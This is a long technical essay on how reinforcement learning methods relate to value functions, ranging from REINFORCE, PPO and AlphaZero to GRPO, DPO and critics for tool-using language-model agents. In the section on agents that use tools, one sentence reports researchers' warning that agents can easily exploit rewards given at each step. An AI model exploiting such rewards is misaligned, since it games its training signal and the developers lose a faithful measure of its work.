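REINFORCE is noisy because it scales each update by the return. In the coin-toss example, returns average about 14 whether the robot waits or recharges, so nearly every update makes the action just taken more likely. The slightly higher return from recharging shows up only over many trials. It helps a great deal to subtract a baseline from the return, where the baseline is a number that depends only on the state. This doesn't bias the gradient, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and so their rates of change add up to 0. With v_π(low) = 14.25 as the baseline, the result averages +0.42 for recharging and −0.42 for waiting. These average differences, q_π(s, a) − v_π(s), are called advantages.

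An actor–critic method learns both a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic. In a simple version, the temporal-difference error replaces the return in the update, so the agent can learn after each step. Sutton and colleagues thought in 2000 that learning a value function was essential for rapid learning and that REINFORCE learned much more slowly. However, some later methods for training language models, such as GRPO, do not use a learned critic.

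Errors in a learned critic could point the policy in the wrong direction, but Sutton and colleagues prove that the critic gives exactly the right gradient under two conditions. The critic must have settled at a local minimum of its average squared error, and its gradient with respect to its own weights must equal ∇π/π. Its remaining errors then cancel out in the policy gradient. Under further technical conditions, alternating between fitting such a critic and taking a small step along the gradient converges to a policy that no small change can improve. Greedy methods with function approximation lacked such a guarantee, partly because a tiny change in an estimate can change the agent's action. Few practical critics meet the two conditions, which may hold only for a critic that is a weighted sum of particular features.

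Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is an actor–critic method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017. It takes several improvement steps on each batch of experience, which is risky because the policy soon differs from the one that gathered the data. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and let Â be its estimated advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min[ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â]

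where clip keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, an advantage of 0.42 for recharging gives the policy a reason to raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.6, but no further until it has gathered new data. The limit restrains the improvement process, while the critic does the evaluation. PPO and other actor–critic methods fit generalized policy iteration closely, and the strong sense covers them.

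### Search and learned models

An agent with a model can look ahead before it acts. The robot with the poor estimates of 4 and 3 chooses to wait on a low battery when it looks one step ahead. When it looks two steps ahead, recharging and then searching is worth 0.9 × [2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3)] = 4.88, while waiting twice is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.7 = 4.33, so it recharges even though its estimates haven't changed. The further ahead the robot looks, the more discounting reduces the effect of errors in its estimates.

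AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, builds on this effect. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. A tree search uses both to explore possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training then shifts the network's suggestions towards the moves the search weighted most heavily, and its win estimates towards the game results. The search therefore serves as policy improvement, and the game results provide the evaluation. Hanna and Corrado likewise describe planning before acting as policy improvement focused on the current state.

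Chess programs can use the rules as their model, but other agents have to learn one from experience. In Dyna, which Sutton proposed in 1990, the agent records what followed each action, simulates transitions from those records, and makes ordinary Q-learning updates on them. The strong sense covers Dyna for the same reason it covers Q-learning. Some agents instead use the model to predict the rewards from several possible sequences of actions, then start the sequence with the best predicted rewards. The strong sense covers these agents too, because they still choose by estimated consequences, but the textbook's sentence about value functions does not, because they may not have one.

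### Evolution strategies, desired returns and imitation

Evolution strategies treat the policy as a sealed box with adjustable weights. The program makes n random changes εᵢ to the weights, scaled by a number σ, runs each altered policy, and moves towards the changes that did well:

θ ← θ + (α/nσ) Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ)εᵢ

F is the total reward from a whole run. If the robot collects more cans after a change to its weights, the program doesn't determine which searches or recharges were responsible. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that evolutionary methods never estimate value functions. They consider this an advantage when the agent cannot sense the full state, as with the robot whose battery gauge has failed.

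Evolution strategies are covered only in the weak sense, because the strong sense requires estimates of the value of states or actions within the run. If the choice of weights counted as a single action and F as an estimate of its value, then comparing any two things by their results would count as estimating values, and the strong sense would exclude nothing.

Return-conditioned models turn the problem around. A model such as the Decision Transformer, from 2021, learns from recorded trajectories to predict which action came next, given the situation and the total reward that followed. To use it, one asks for a high return and takes the action it predicts. If b is the policy that produced the records, a perfectly trained model chooses actions according to

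π(a | s, g) ∝ b(a | s) Pr{G = g | s, a}

The last factor describes an action's long-run consequences, so the model has learned something about them. But it predicts which action usually accompanied a return of g, which may not be the action with the best average return. Suppose the robot has a low battery and one step left. Waiting brings 1, while searching brings 2 or −3 and averages 0. Given a target return of 2, the model always searches, because no other action ever brought 2. The model is a borderline case because it learns about consequences but does not use their expected value to choose actions.

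The simplest form of imitation learning uses no reward. The program adjusts the policy to maximize Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) over an expert's recorded states and actions. If the expert recharges on a low battery, a robot that copies the expert will too, without estimating what recharging leads to. If the owner later reduces the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 0.5, a Q-learner that keeps exploring will find that searching now gives a higher return, while the imitator will go on recharging. One can still score the imitator's policy by expected return, so the formulation covers imitation in the weak sense. Inverse reinforcement learning does estimate consequences if it optimizes its inferred reward with a value-based method.

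| Method | What it estimates | From what data | Sense in which it is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, deep Q-networks | Best achievable return after each action | Single transitions, from any policy | Strong |
| REINFORCE | Return after each action, from one sample | Complete returns under the current policy | Borderline |
| Actor–critic methods, PPO | Values or advantages under the current policy | Recent steps under that policy or one close to it | Strong |
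| Tree search with learned values | Values of positions and of the moves available now | Simulated continuations and finished games | Strong |
| Learned world models | Next states and rewards, and usually values | Recorded and simulated transitions | Strong |
| Evolution strategies | Return of each whole policy | Complete runs of many policies | Weak only |
| Return-conditioned models | Which actions accompany which returns | Recorded trajectories with their returns | Borderline |
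| Imitation | Which action the expert would take | The expert's states and actions | Weak only |

"Almost all" is therefore an overstatement if each family counts once. It is more accurate for the algorithms in textbooks, most of which belong to families marked "strong" in the last column.

### Rival ways of unifying the field

In *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) begin by noting that two research communities study the same MDPs separately. They sort algorithms by whether they have a model, and by whether they permanently store a solution for all states or compute a temporary solution for states around the current one. They define having a model as being able to query the environment's dynamics at any state and action, in any order. A learner without a model has to continue from wherever its last action took it.

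Moerland and colleagues define planning as using a model and storing only a temporary, local solution, and reinforcement learning as storing a global one. AlphaZero and value iteration use a model and store a global solution, so both count as model-based reinforcement learning under these definitions. Their framework also breaks algorithms down by choices such as which state to work on next and how to pass values back from later states. Q-learning, dynamic programming and A\*, a classic method for finding shortest paths, are different combinations of these choices.

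The framework covers so many algorithms partly because it excludes some kinds of methods. Moerland and colleagues leave out evolutionary methods, which need only a score for each policy and don't use the structure of an MDP. They also exclude planning outside MDPs. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Sequential Decision Making*, Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares (2023) object that this omits methods with symbolic knowledge, such as classical planning, which uses logical descriptions of what each action requires and changes.

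Their own proposal, which they call preliminary, defines a task as a set of MDPs to train on and another set to test on. The solution of an MDP is a probability distribution that gives better policies more weight. The MDP's difficulty is the distance between this distribution and one that weights all policies equally. With four policies, the difficulty is 0 if all are equally good and 0.75 if only one works. They also hypothesize that every method, symbolic or not, repeatedly improves an estimate of the solution using knowledge of the task.

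A more direct challenge to the central place of value functions comes from operations research, the study of practical decisions such as scheduling and stock control. Powell (2019), in *From Reinforcement Learning to Optimal Control*, counts more than 15 communities working on sequential decisions and argues that all their policies belong to four classes or combine them:

- Policy function approximations map states directly to actions. The robot could recharge whenever its charge falls below 20 per cent, with the 20 tuned by trial.
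- Cost function approximations optimize a simplified problem with tuned adjustments, such as an airline schedule with spare time built in.
- Value function approximations choose by the next reward plus an estimated value of the next state.
- Direct lookahead approximations plan over a simplified model of the future. Monte Carlo tree search, the kind that AlphaZero uses, belongs here.

The robot shows that two of these classes can produce the same policy. Suppose it chooses the action that maximizes the expected next reward plus θ times the probability of ending with a high battery. On a low battery it recharges if θ is above 1, and on a high battery it searches if θ is below 5, so any θ between 1 and 5 produces the best policy. If the owner finds such a θ by trying several values, the method is a cost function approximation. If the owner instead calculates θ from the Bellman optimality equation,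 as 0.9 × (16.95 − 15.25) ≈ 1.5, the method is a value function approximation. Powell similarly notes that a value function tuned by its results no longer estimates the value of being in a state. Whether the strong sense covers a method therefore depends on how the method gets its numbers, which may not be clear from the finished policy.

Powell believes that tuned policies, from the first two classes, solve the vast majority of real problems and that the academic literature is heavily biased towards the other two classes, but he gives no count. There is better evidence that no class is always best. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (2020) cites a 2016 study by Powell and Meisel of an energy storage problem, in which any of the four classes could work best depending on the data. *Adaptive Self-Improvement for Smarter Energy Systems using Agentic Policy Search* (2025) uses the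 same four classes to guide a language model that searches for policies.

Powell's list is a useful corrective to the textbook's claim because it gives equal standing to policies without value functions. But the list classifies finished policies, while generalized policy iteration describes how an agent learns one. For example, PPO usually produces a neural network that maps states directly to actions. That policy belongs to Powell's first class, even though PPO uses a value function during training.

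### Whether so broad a scheme explains anything

A scheme that fits every algorithm cannot be used to predict which one will work. Powell's four classes cover nearly every policy by definition, because a policy function approximation can be any rule that acts without solving an optimization problem, and the other three classes cover the rules that do solve one. The scheme Núñez-Molina and colleagues describe, repeatedly improving an estimate of the solution, also fits most human problem-solving. This criticism applies less to generalized policy iteration, which excludes evolution strategies and imitation as long as "value" keeps its narrow meaning.

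Defenders reply that common schemes help people invent algorithms by recombining parts. AlphaZero combines search with learned values, and Dyna combines planning with Q-learning. Powell suggests ending a fixed-length lookahead with an estimated value, which should give better results for the same length. Powell also suggests penalizing a value-based policy for departing too far from a simple rule.

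The historical record only partly supports this reply. The 1983 pole-balancing program that puzzled Watkins was an actor–critic method, and its inventors built it before anyone had connected it to dynamic programming, so the scheme explained an algorithm that already existed. The scheme did lead to something new later, when the policy gradient theorem gave researchers conditions under which actor–critic methods converge. Even when a combination succeeds, its inventors may not have needed the general scheme to find it.

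A better test is whether the scheme predicts anything surprising. Hanna and Corrado used policy iteration to work out when an agent would learn to think before acting. They extended an MDP with thought actions that change only the agent's internal state and bring no reward. With discounting, these actions only delay the reward, so an optimal policy never uses them. But policy improvement can choose a thought action if it leads to an internal state in which the agent's current policy does better. In effect, the agent then performs a step of policy improvement before acting again.

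In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent in a corridor of ten positions has two internal states. In one it always walks away from the goal, and in the other towards it. After one round of policy iteration, the agent learns to think, which here means switching to the better internal state, and then walk to the goal. After four rounds it goes straight there from nearby positions but still thinks first when far away. After ten it never thinks. The result implies that reward can teach an agent to think only if its initial policy already contains better behavior to switch to. They tested this by looking for the same conditions in open language models, and found them.

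### Models and plans inside trained agents

An agent may contain estimates that nobody built into it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation because the world is its own best model.

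They consider goals made of up to n steps that the agent must achieve in order, in a finite environment that it observes fully and where it can get from any state to any other. Let δ be a limit on the agent's failure rate, so that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can watch the agent's choices for different goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

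√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. For example, the robot could succeed either by needing at most k rescues in a long series of searches on a low battery, or by needing more than k. A competent robot will switch from one goal to the other when k is near 40 per cent of the searches, which reveals the 0.4 in its table. With δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1,001.

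In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about these agents. Richens and colleagues still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain any information about the probabilities. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with a single task. The can-collecting robot's best policy is to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low, but many different tables would lead to the same policy, so nobody could work out the 0.8 or the 0.6 by watching the robot. The simple controller in Baltieri and colleagues' hidden-bit example likewise reveals only part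 of its environment.

A policy that determines a model need not use it to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Evidence of planning has to come from examining the network's internal workings. Hanna and Corrado cite a 2025 study by Bush and colleagues, which found that a network trained with model-free methods internally proposed and evaluated sequences of future actions. Earlier researchers had designed the network's architecture in the hope that planning would emerge, so other networks may not do the same.

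These findings are about the trained agent rather than the training process that the table of methods describes. If evolution strategies produced an agent that could achieve many long goals, the theorem would guarantee that its policy contained an accurate model of the environment, even though the training method had estimated only the returns of whole policies.

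## Language-model training as a test of the formulation

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and training can reward it for good answers. This fits the formulation in two ways, only one of which involves long-run consequences to estimate.

### One action per token or one per answer

In the usual version, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The environment appends that token to the text, with no randomness. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token or reaches a length limit. A verifier then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and all earlier rewards are 0. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) attributes the popularity of this MDP to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025.

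The state is the full history, so it has the Markov property but never repeats. A language model can still learn from such states because it has already learned to treat similar texts alike. The model's designers also know the transitions exactly, which is an unusual advantage over the can-collecting robot. A program can return to any half-written answer and continue it differently, which counts as having a model under Moerland and colleagues' definition.

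In the other version, the whole answer is a single action. The agent sees a prompt, picks one answer, receives a reward, and the episode ends. A problem with a situation and a choice but no later states is called a contextual bandit. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the agent can choose among more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

The simplest learning rule makes the same update in both versions. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for a prompt x and an answer y,

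log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In the bandit version, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of the left-hand side by the reward R. In the token version, it multiplies the gradient of each term on the right by the return that followed that token. The only reward comes at the end, and designers usually set γ to 1, so every token's return is also R. The two versions differ only when an algorithm estimates the reward a half-written answer will receive.

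### Group relative policy optimization

PPO makes such estimates with its critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives three reasons why developers of language models often drop the critic. A separate critic for a model with 70 billion parameters takes up another 140 gigabytes of memory. Predicting the reward from part of an answer is very hard. Early in training, the critic's poor predictions destabilize the policy.

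Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with a comparison between answers:

1. The model samples a group of G answers to the same prompt.
2. A verifier or other scorer gives each answer i a reward rᵢ.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, giving the advantage Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).
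4. Every token in answer i receives the advantage Aᵢ, and the program adjusts the model's weights with PPO's clipped update, often with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose the model gives five answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.6/0.49 ≈ 1.22, and each wrong one has −0.4/0.49 ≈ −0.82. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 2 and the others would each have −0.5. If all five were correct or all five wrong, every reward would equal the mean, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

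The mean of 0.4 estimates the value of the starting state, which is the model's chance of answering this question correctly. GRPO does not estimate the value of any later state. Suppose one of the wrong answers contains the right equation followed by an arithmetic error. Every token gets −0.82, including those in the equation. If the equation helps, it will appear more often in correct answers, so over many samples its tokens will gain more than they lose. The update is reasonable on average but noisy. Like REINFORCE, GRPO is a borderline case for the strong sense of "cover".

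Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Bringing Value Models Back* that giving every token the same credit effectively turns writing an answer into a contextual bandit problem.

### Is this only supervised learning?

Samineni and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO, as commonly applied to language models, is effectively supervised learning. They attribute this to two structural assumptions, that the state is just the sequence of actions so far and that a single final reward is divided evenly among all the tokens.

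Their algebra starts from GRPO's objective. They drop the penalty for moving away from the original model and assume that PPO's clipping has no effect. Since all tokens in an answer share one advantage, the objective becomes

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ / Lᵢ) Σₜ ρᵢₜ ]

where ρᵢₜ is PPO's probability ratio for token t of answer i, and Lᵢ is the answer's length. With a reward of 0 or 1, all correct answers in a group share one positive advantage, and all wrong ones share one negative advantage. The gradient of ρ is ρ∇ log π. Each update therefore raises the log-probability of the tokens in correct answers and lowers it for those in wrong answers. Supervised training also raises the log-probability of given text, so the difference seems to come down to the weights and the negative examples.

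To test this, they compared GRPO with filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. In each round of fine-tuning, the current model samples five answers per question and a verifier marks each one as correct or wrong. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a constant weight of 0.5 for both. They ran the comparison with two small Qwen-2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target.

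| Model | Test | Accuracy before training (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | 0.6 | 65 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K | 22.7 | 85 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | Countdown | 4.5 | 45 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Countdown | 9.7 | 70 |

On GSM8K, filtered training on both correct and wrong answers was almost indistinguishable from GRPO, and training on correct answers alone did about as well. Training on wrong answers alone also did comparably on GSM8K, but it did much worse on Countdown. On Countdown, GRPO did better than training on correct answers with the larger model but slightly worse with the smaller one.

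Samineni and colleagues ran each method with only two random seeds because of the cost. Two runs can rule out a huge difference between methods, but overlapping confidence intervals from so few runs are weak evidence that the methods are equal. The models were also very small. Part of the rise from 0.6 to 65 per cent in five passes through 7,500 problems probably came from learning to present answers in a form the verifier accepts, which almost any method could teach.

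Every policy-gradient method has this form, so the algebra proves less than the title suggests. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned critic for every token, and its objective is still a weighted sum of log-probabilities. By this argument, a robot learning to walk with an actor–critic method would also be doing supervised learning.

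The source of the training data is a better test. In filtered training, the model produces its own answers, the only feedback is whether each answer was good, and training on that feedback changes what the model tries next. This is evaluative feedback, and training on correct answers alone is close to REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. The experiment therefore compares two simple reinforcement learning methods. It does support Samineni and colleagues' other claim that the problem is a degenerate MDP, because none of these results, on short mathematics questions with one final reward, required an estimate of long-run value. Samineni and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning may be very useful for reasoning and that other ways of describing a language model as an MDP may not have this defect.

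### Expected reward and likelihood

Supervised learning and reinforcement learning can also have different objectives, even when every reward is 0 or 1. Let p be the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average of p over questions, while maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised learning, maximizes the average of log p. Since the gradient of log p is ∇p/p, maximum likelihood gives much more weight to questions the model rarely gets right.

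Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection exact with the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k attempts all fail. Maximizing expected reward keeps only the first term, so it is a first-order approximation of maximum likelihood. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a third weighting, which for large groups is 1/√(p(1 − p)):

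| Chance of a correct answer | Weight on ∇p: expected reward | GRPO | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Tajwar and colleagues also prove that the maximum-likelihood gradient is the average of ∇ log π over correct answers only. If two of five sampled answers are correct, REINFORCE adds up ∇ log π for those two and divides by five. Dividing by two instead gives an estimate that approaches the maximum-likelihood gradient as the number of sampled answers grows. Filtered training therefore approximates maximum likelihood if it gives the same total weight to every question with at least one correct answer.

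They tested the difference on image classification, where the likelihood can be computed exactly. Ordinary supervised training improved steadily, and their method came close to it when it had enough guesses. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with 1,024 guesses per image. Reinforcement learning and supervised learning can therefore behave very differently on hard problems, a difference that small models on GSM8K may not reveal.

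### Why answers get longer

Models trained with GRPO often write longer answers as training goes on. DeepSeek's researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect and check its work. Samineni and colleagues instead attribute it to the objective's division by Lᵢ, the answer's length in tokens, which spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens.

In the group of five, a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets −0.0082 per token, and one of 400 tokens gets −0.0020. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For correct answers, the bias favors short ones, which get 0.0122 per token at 100 tokens, compared with 0.0031 at 400. On Countdown, wrong answers did become longer during training, while the length of correct ones stayed fairly stable.

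This pattern fits their account, but it has another possible cause. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which may need longer attempts. A direct test would train the same model with and without the division. Samineni and colleagues mention a variant called Dr. GRPO that removes the division, but did not include it in their comparison.

Later results suggest that the effect depends on the rest of the method. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also divide by each answer's length in *FlashREINFORCE*, but their model's answers became shorter over 6,000 updates. When they weighted all tokens equally instead, answers grew until 45.3 per cent hit the length limit. Their method samples one answer per prompt and subtracts the average reward of the whole batch. Suppose a batch has one correct answer of 100 tokens and one wrong answer of 300, with advantages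 of 0.5 and −0.5. Weighting all tokens equally gives the wrong answer three times as much influence as the correct one, while dividing by length gives them equal influence.

The length bias therefore comes from how the program averages its updates, not from treating text as an MDP, because the policy gradient theorem contains no division by length.

### Learning from preferences without sampling

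Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, moves further from the usual loop. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model to maximize a learned reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. For any reward R, the policy that best balances reward and penalty is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β)

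where π₀ is the original model. Solving for R gives β log [π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. A program can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and fit the policy directly. If people preferred answer y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

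where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 1.5 times as likely as it was originally, and the rejected one 0.75 times as likely. The difference is 0.1 × log 2 ≈ 0.07, so the policy implies a 51.7 per cent chance that people prefer the first answer. The loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.659.

*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes the training objective of direct preference optimization (DPO) as a simple binary cross-entropy loss, the same kind used to train spam filters. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor an explicit reinforcement learning phase. In basic DPO, the model learns from pairs of answers collected beforehand and doesn't generate its own during training, so it cannot try something new and find out how good it is.

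DPO takes its objective, an expected reward with a penalty, from the reinforcement learning formulation, but the formulation describes little of how DPO learns. DPO compares whole answers and does not estimate what will follow from a partial one, so the formulation covers it only in the weak sense. The argument that language-model training needs no long-run estimation is stronger for DPO than for GRPO.

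### Agents that use tools

The bandit version does not fit an agent that browses the web or repairs software, because one choice of answer no longer determines the whole episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, treats such work as a POMDP in which each action is a complete response and the environment replies between actions. The reply may depend on things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a file it hasn't opened.

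These episodes are also long. Zhang puts them at about 500 tokens for an easy mathematics problem and more than 30,000 for a hard one, while agents commonly use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 or more turns. In one software-repair setup, episodes averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and fails, GRPO penalizes dozens of sensible later turns as heavily as the bad call. Working out which actions deserve credit for a result is called credit assignment.

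One solution that needs no critic is to return to a point in the middle of an answer, have the model continue from there several times, and average the rewards. This is Monte Carlo evaluation of a partial answer. Suppose that, in the answer with the right equation and the arithmetic slip, six of eight continuations succeed from just after the equation, but only one of eight succeeds from just after the slip. The slip then has an advantage of 1/8 − 6/8 = −0.625. Shan and colleagues note that the extra continuations greatly increase the computation needed for training. The method may also be impossible when the agent uses tools, because restoring the text of a conversation does not restore the files or web pages that the agent changed.

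Other methods use attempts the agent has already made. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) lists several, including GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. Suppose an agent reaches the same error message in three attempts at a task. In two of them it opens the log file and eventually succeeds, and in the third it reinstalls the program and fails. The average reward from that state is 2/3, so opening the log gets an advantage of 1/3 and reinstalling gets −2/3. This comparison depends on states repeating, which is more likely in a small set of web pages than in free-form writing.

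Researchers can also add a reward at each step using a model trained to judge intermediate work. Unlike potential-based shaping, these rewards can change which policy is best, and Shan and colleagues warn that agents can easily exploit them. A value estimate used only as a baseline doesn't change the objective, so its errors make learning noisier but don't give the agent anything new to exploit.

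### Can a critic learn the values?

Shan and colleagues tested whether critics fail because they are too small. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict one fixed model's chance of success from partial solutions, repeating each run ten times. Larger critics were no more accurate, and results varied sharply between runs. Shan and colleagues suggest that an ordinary critic cannot do enough computation because it must produce its estimate in a single pass. Computing the values in some decision problems takes many sequential steps, which a network of fixed depth is widely believed to be unable to carry out.

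Their own critic reasons in words before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the size and recent success rate of the model it is judging, because the value of a half-written proof depends on which model will finish it. Even GPT-5 was a poor judge without enough of this information. The new critic was more accurate and led to better results in mathematics than an ordinary critic or no critic, although writing out its reasoning takes extra computation.

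Hou and colleagues kept an ordinary critic and changed how it learns. They update it twice for every update of the policy and freeze part of its network. They also change the temporal-difference error at the end of each turn, so that it links the last token the model wrote to the first token it writes after the tool's reply:

δ = r + γV(first token of the next turn) − V(last token of this turn)

The critic therefore never has to predict the value of text that the tool produced. With the critic, the model learns from one attempt per prompt instead of a group. They compared the results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two mathematics tests and on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair:

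| Training method | AIME 2025 (%) | BeyondAIME (%) | SWE-Bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with their improved clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
| One attempt, compared with the average of recent rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 | not reported |
| One attempt, with a learned critic | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |

On software repair, the untrained model scored 23.0 per cent, so the method with a critic gained 6.8 points and GRPO gained 4.0. Using smaller actions also helped. After 400 training steps, estimating a value for every token gave 89.8 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 87.3 for the better of two methods that treated each turn as one action. Hou and colleagues averaged repeated evaluations but did not report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller gaps may be partly chance.

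Hu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, provide the strongest evidence on the other side. Their method uses one attempt per prompt and no critic, and it discards attempts from versions of the model that differ too much from the current one. On three mathematics tests where models could run Python code, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this method averaged 37.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 for GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 67.1 per cent, compared with 60.3. With GRPO, the smaller model stopped using Python within about 200 steps.

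Most of this advantage came from Hu and colleagues' other improvements, not from replacing groups with single attempts. When they gave a group-based method all of those improvements in a separate experiment, it finished within half a point of their single-attempt method. GRPO's failures on long tasks may therefore be due more to old data and the weighting of updates than to the missing critic. The poor result for recent average rewards in the table above may also not be due to the baseline itself, since Hu and colleagues made a similar one work.

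Smaller comparisons are also mixed. *NINJA* (2026), which trains agents to find the code responsible for a reported fault, finds that PPO with a critic outperforms DAPO, a relative of GRPO that has no critic. *SAPO* (2026) puts the policy and the value estimate in a single model, which saves the memory a separate critic would need, and reports matching PPO and clearly beating GRPO. But in *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), PPO and GRPO reached similar scores on most measures. GRPO's reward sometimes collapsed during training, while PPO was steadier but slower because its critic took a long time to become reliable. The paper's own method, which works out afterwards which actions were valuable, was fast and stable without a critic.

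These results are stronger evidence for estimating the value of intermediate steps in long tasks than for any particular method of doing so. A critic is one such method and has become workable again for large models, but Hu and colleagues' results show that long tasks do not always require one.

### What developers disclose

Several developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, published details in 2026 of how they trained them. Their choices may not be typical of companies that keep their models closed.

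Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, reports in *GLM-5* (2026) that it trained agents in more than 10,000 software-engineering environments and on terminal and search tasks. The model learned from attempts as they finished, without waiting for the slowest. Hou and colleagues say that training for the later GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, used their single-attempt method, so at least one large released model has learned with a critic.

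In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA used GRPO to train a model on multi-turn tool use, with 32 prompts at a time and 16 attempts at each. The model's score on 500 public tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, rose from about 48 to 56. With further training, the model continued to cover more of each task, but the official score, which counts only results above a threshold, stopped rising.

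The American company Reflection describes a much larger run in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Its model made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks on about 10,500 processors and was still improving as the company added computing power.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek still uses GRPO to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. But it has replaced the later stage, in which one model learned from rewards in many areas at once, with on-policy distillation. In this method the final model, called the student, writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. With more than ten specialists E₁, E₂ and so on, and weights wᵢ, the loss is

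L = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Reflection also used on-policy distillation to combine a model trained for safety with one trained for general ability.

On-policy distillation combines features of reinforcement and supervised learning. As in reinforcement learning, the student learns from situations that its own choices produced. But the feedback is instructive, as in supervised learning, because the specialist's probabilities at each token show what the student should have written. Earlier versions passed this feedback to a reinforcement learning algorithm, using log(π_E/π) as the advantage of the token the student chose. DeepSeek found that this made training noisy and often unstable, so it compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary instead. The final model therefore gets detailed credit for each token without a critic, but the method depends on specialists already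 trained with reinforcement learning.
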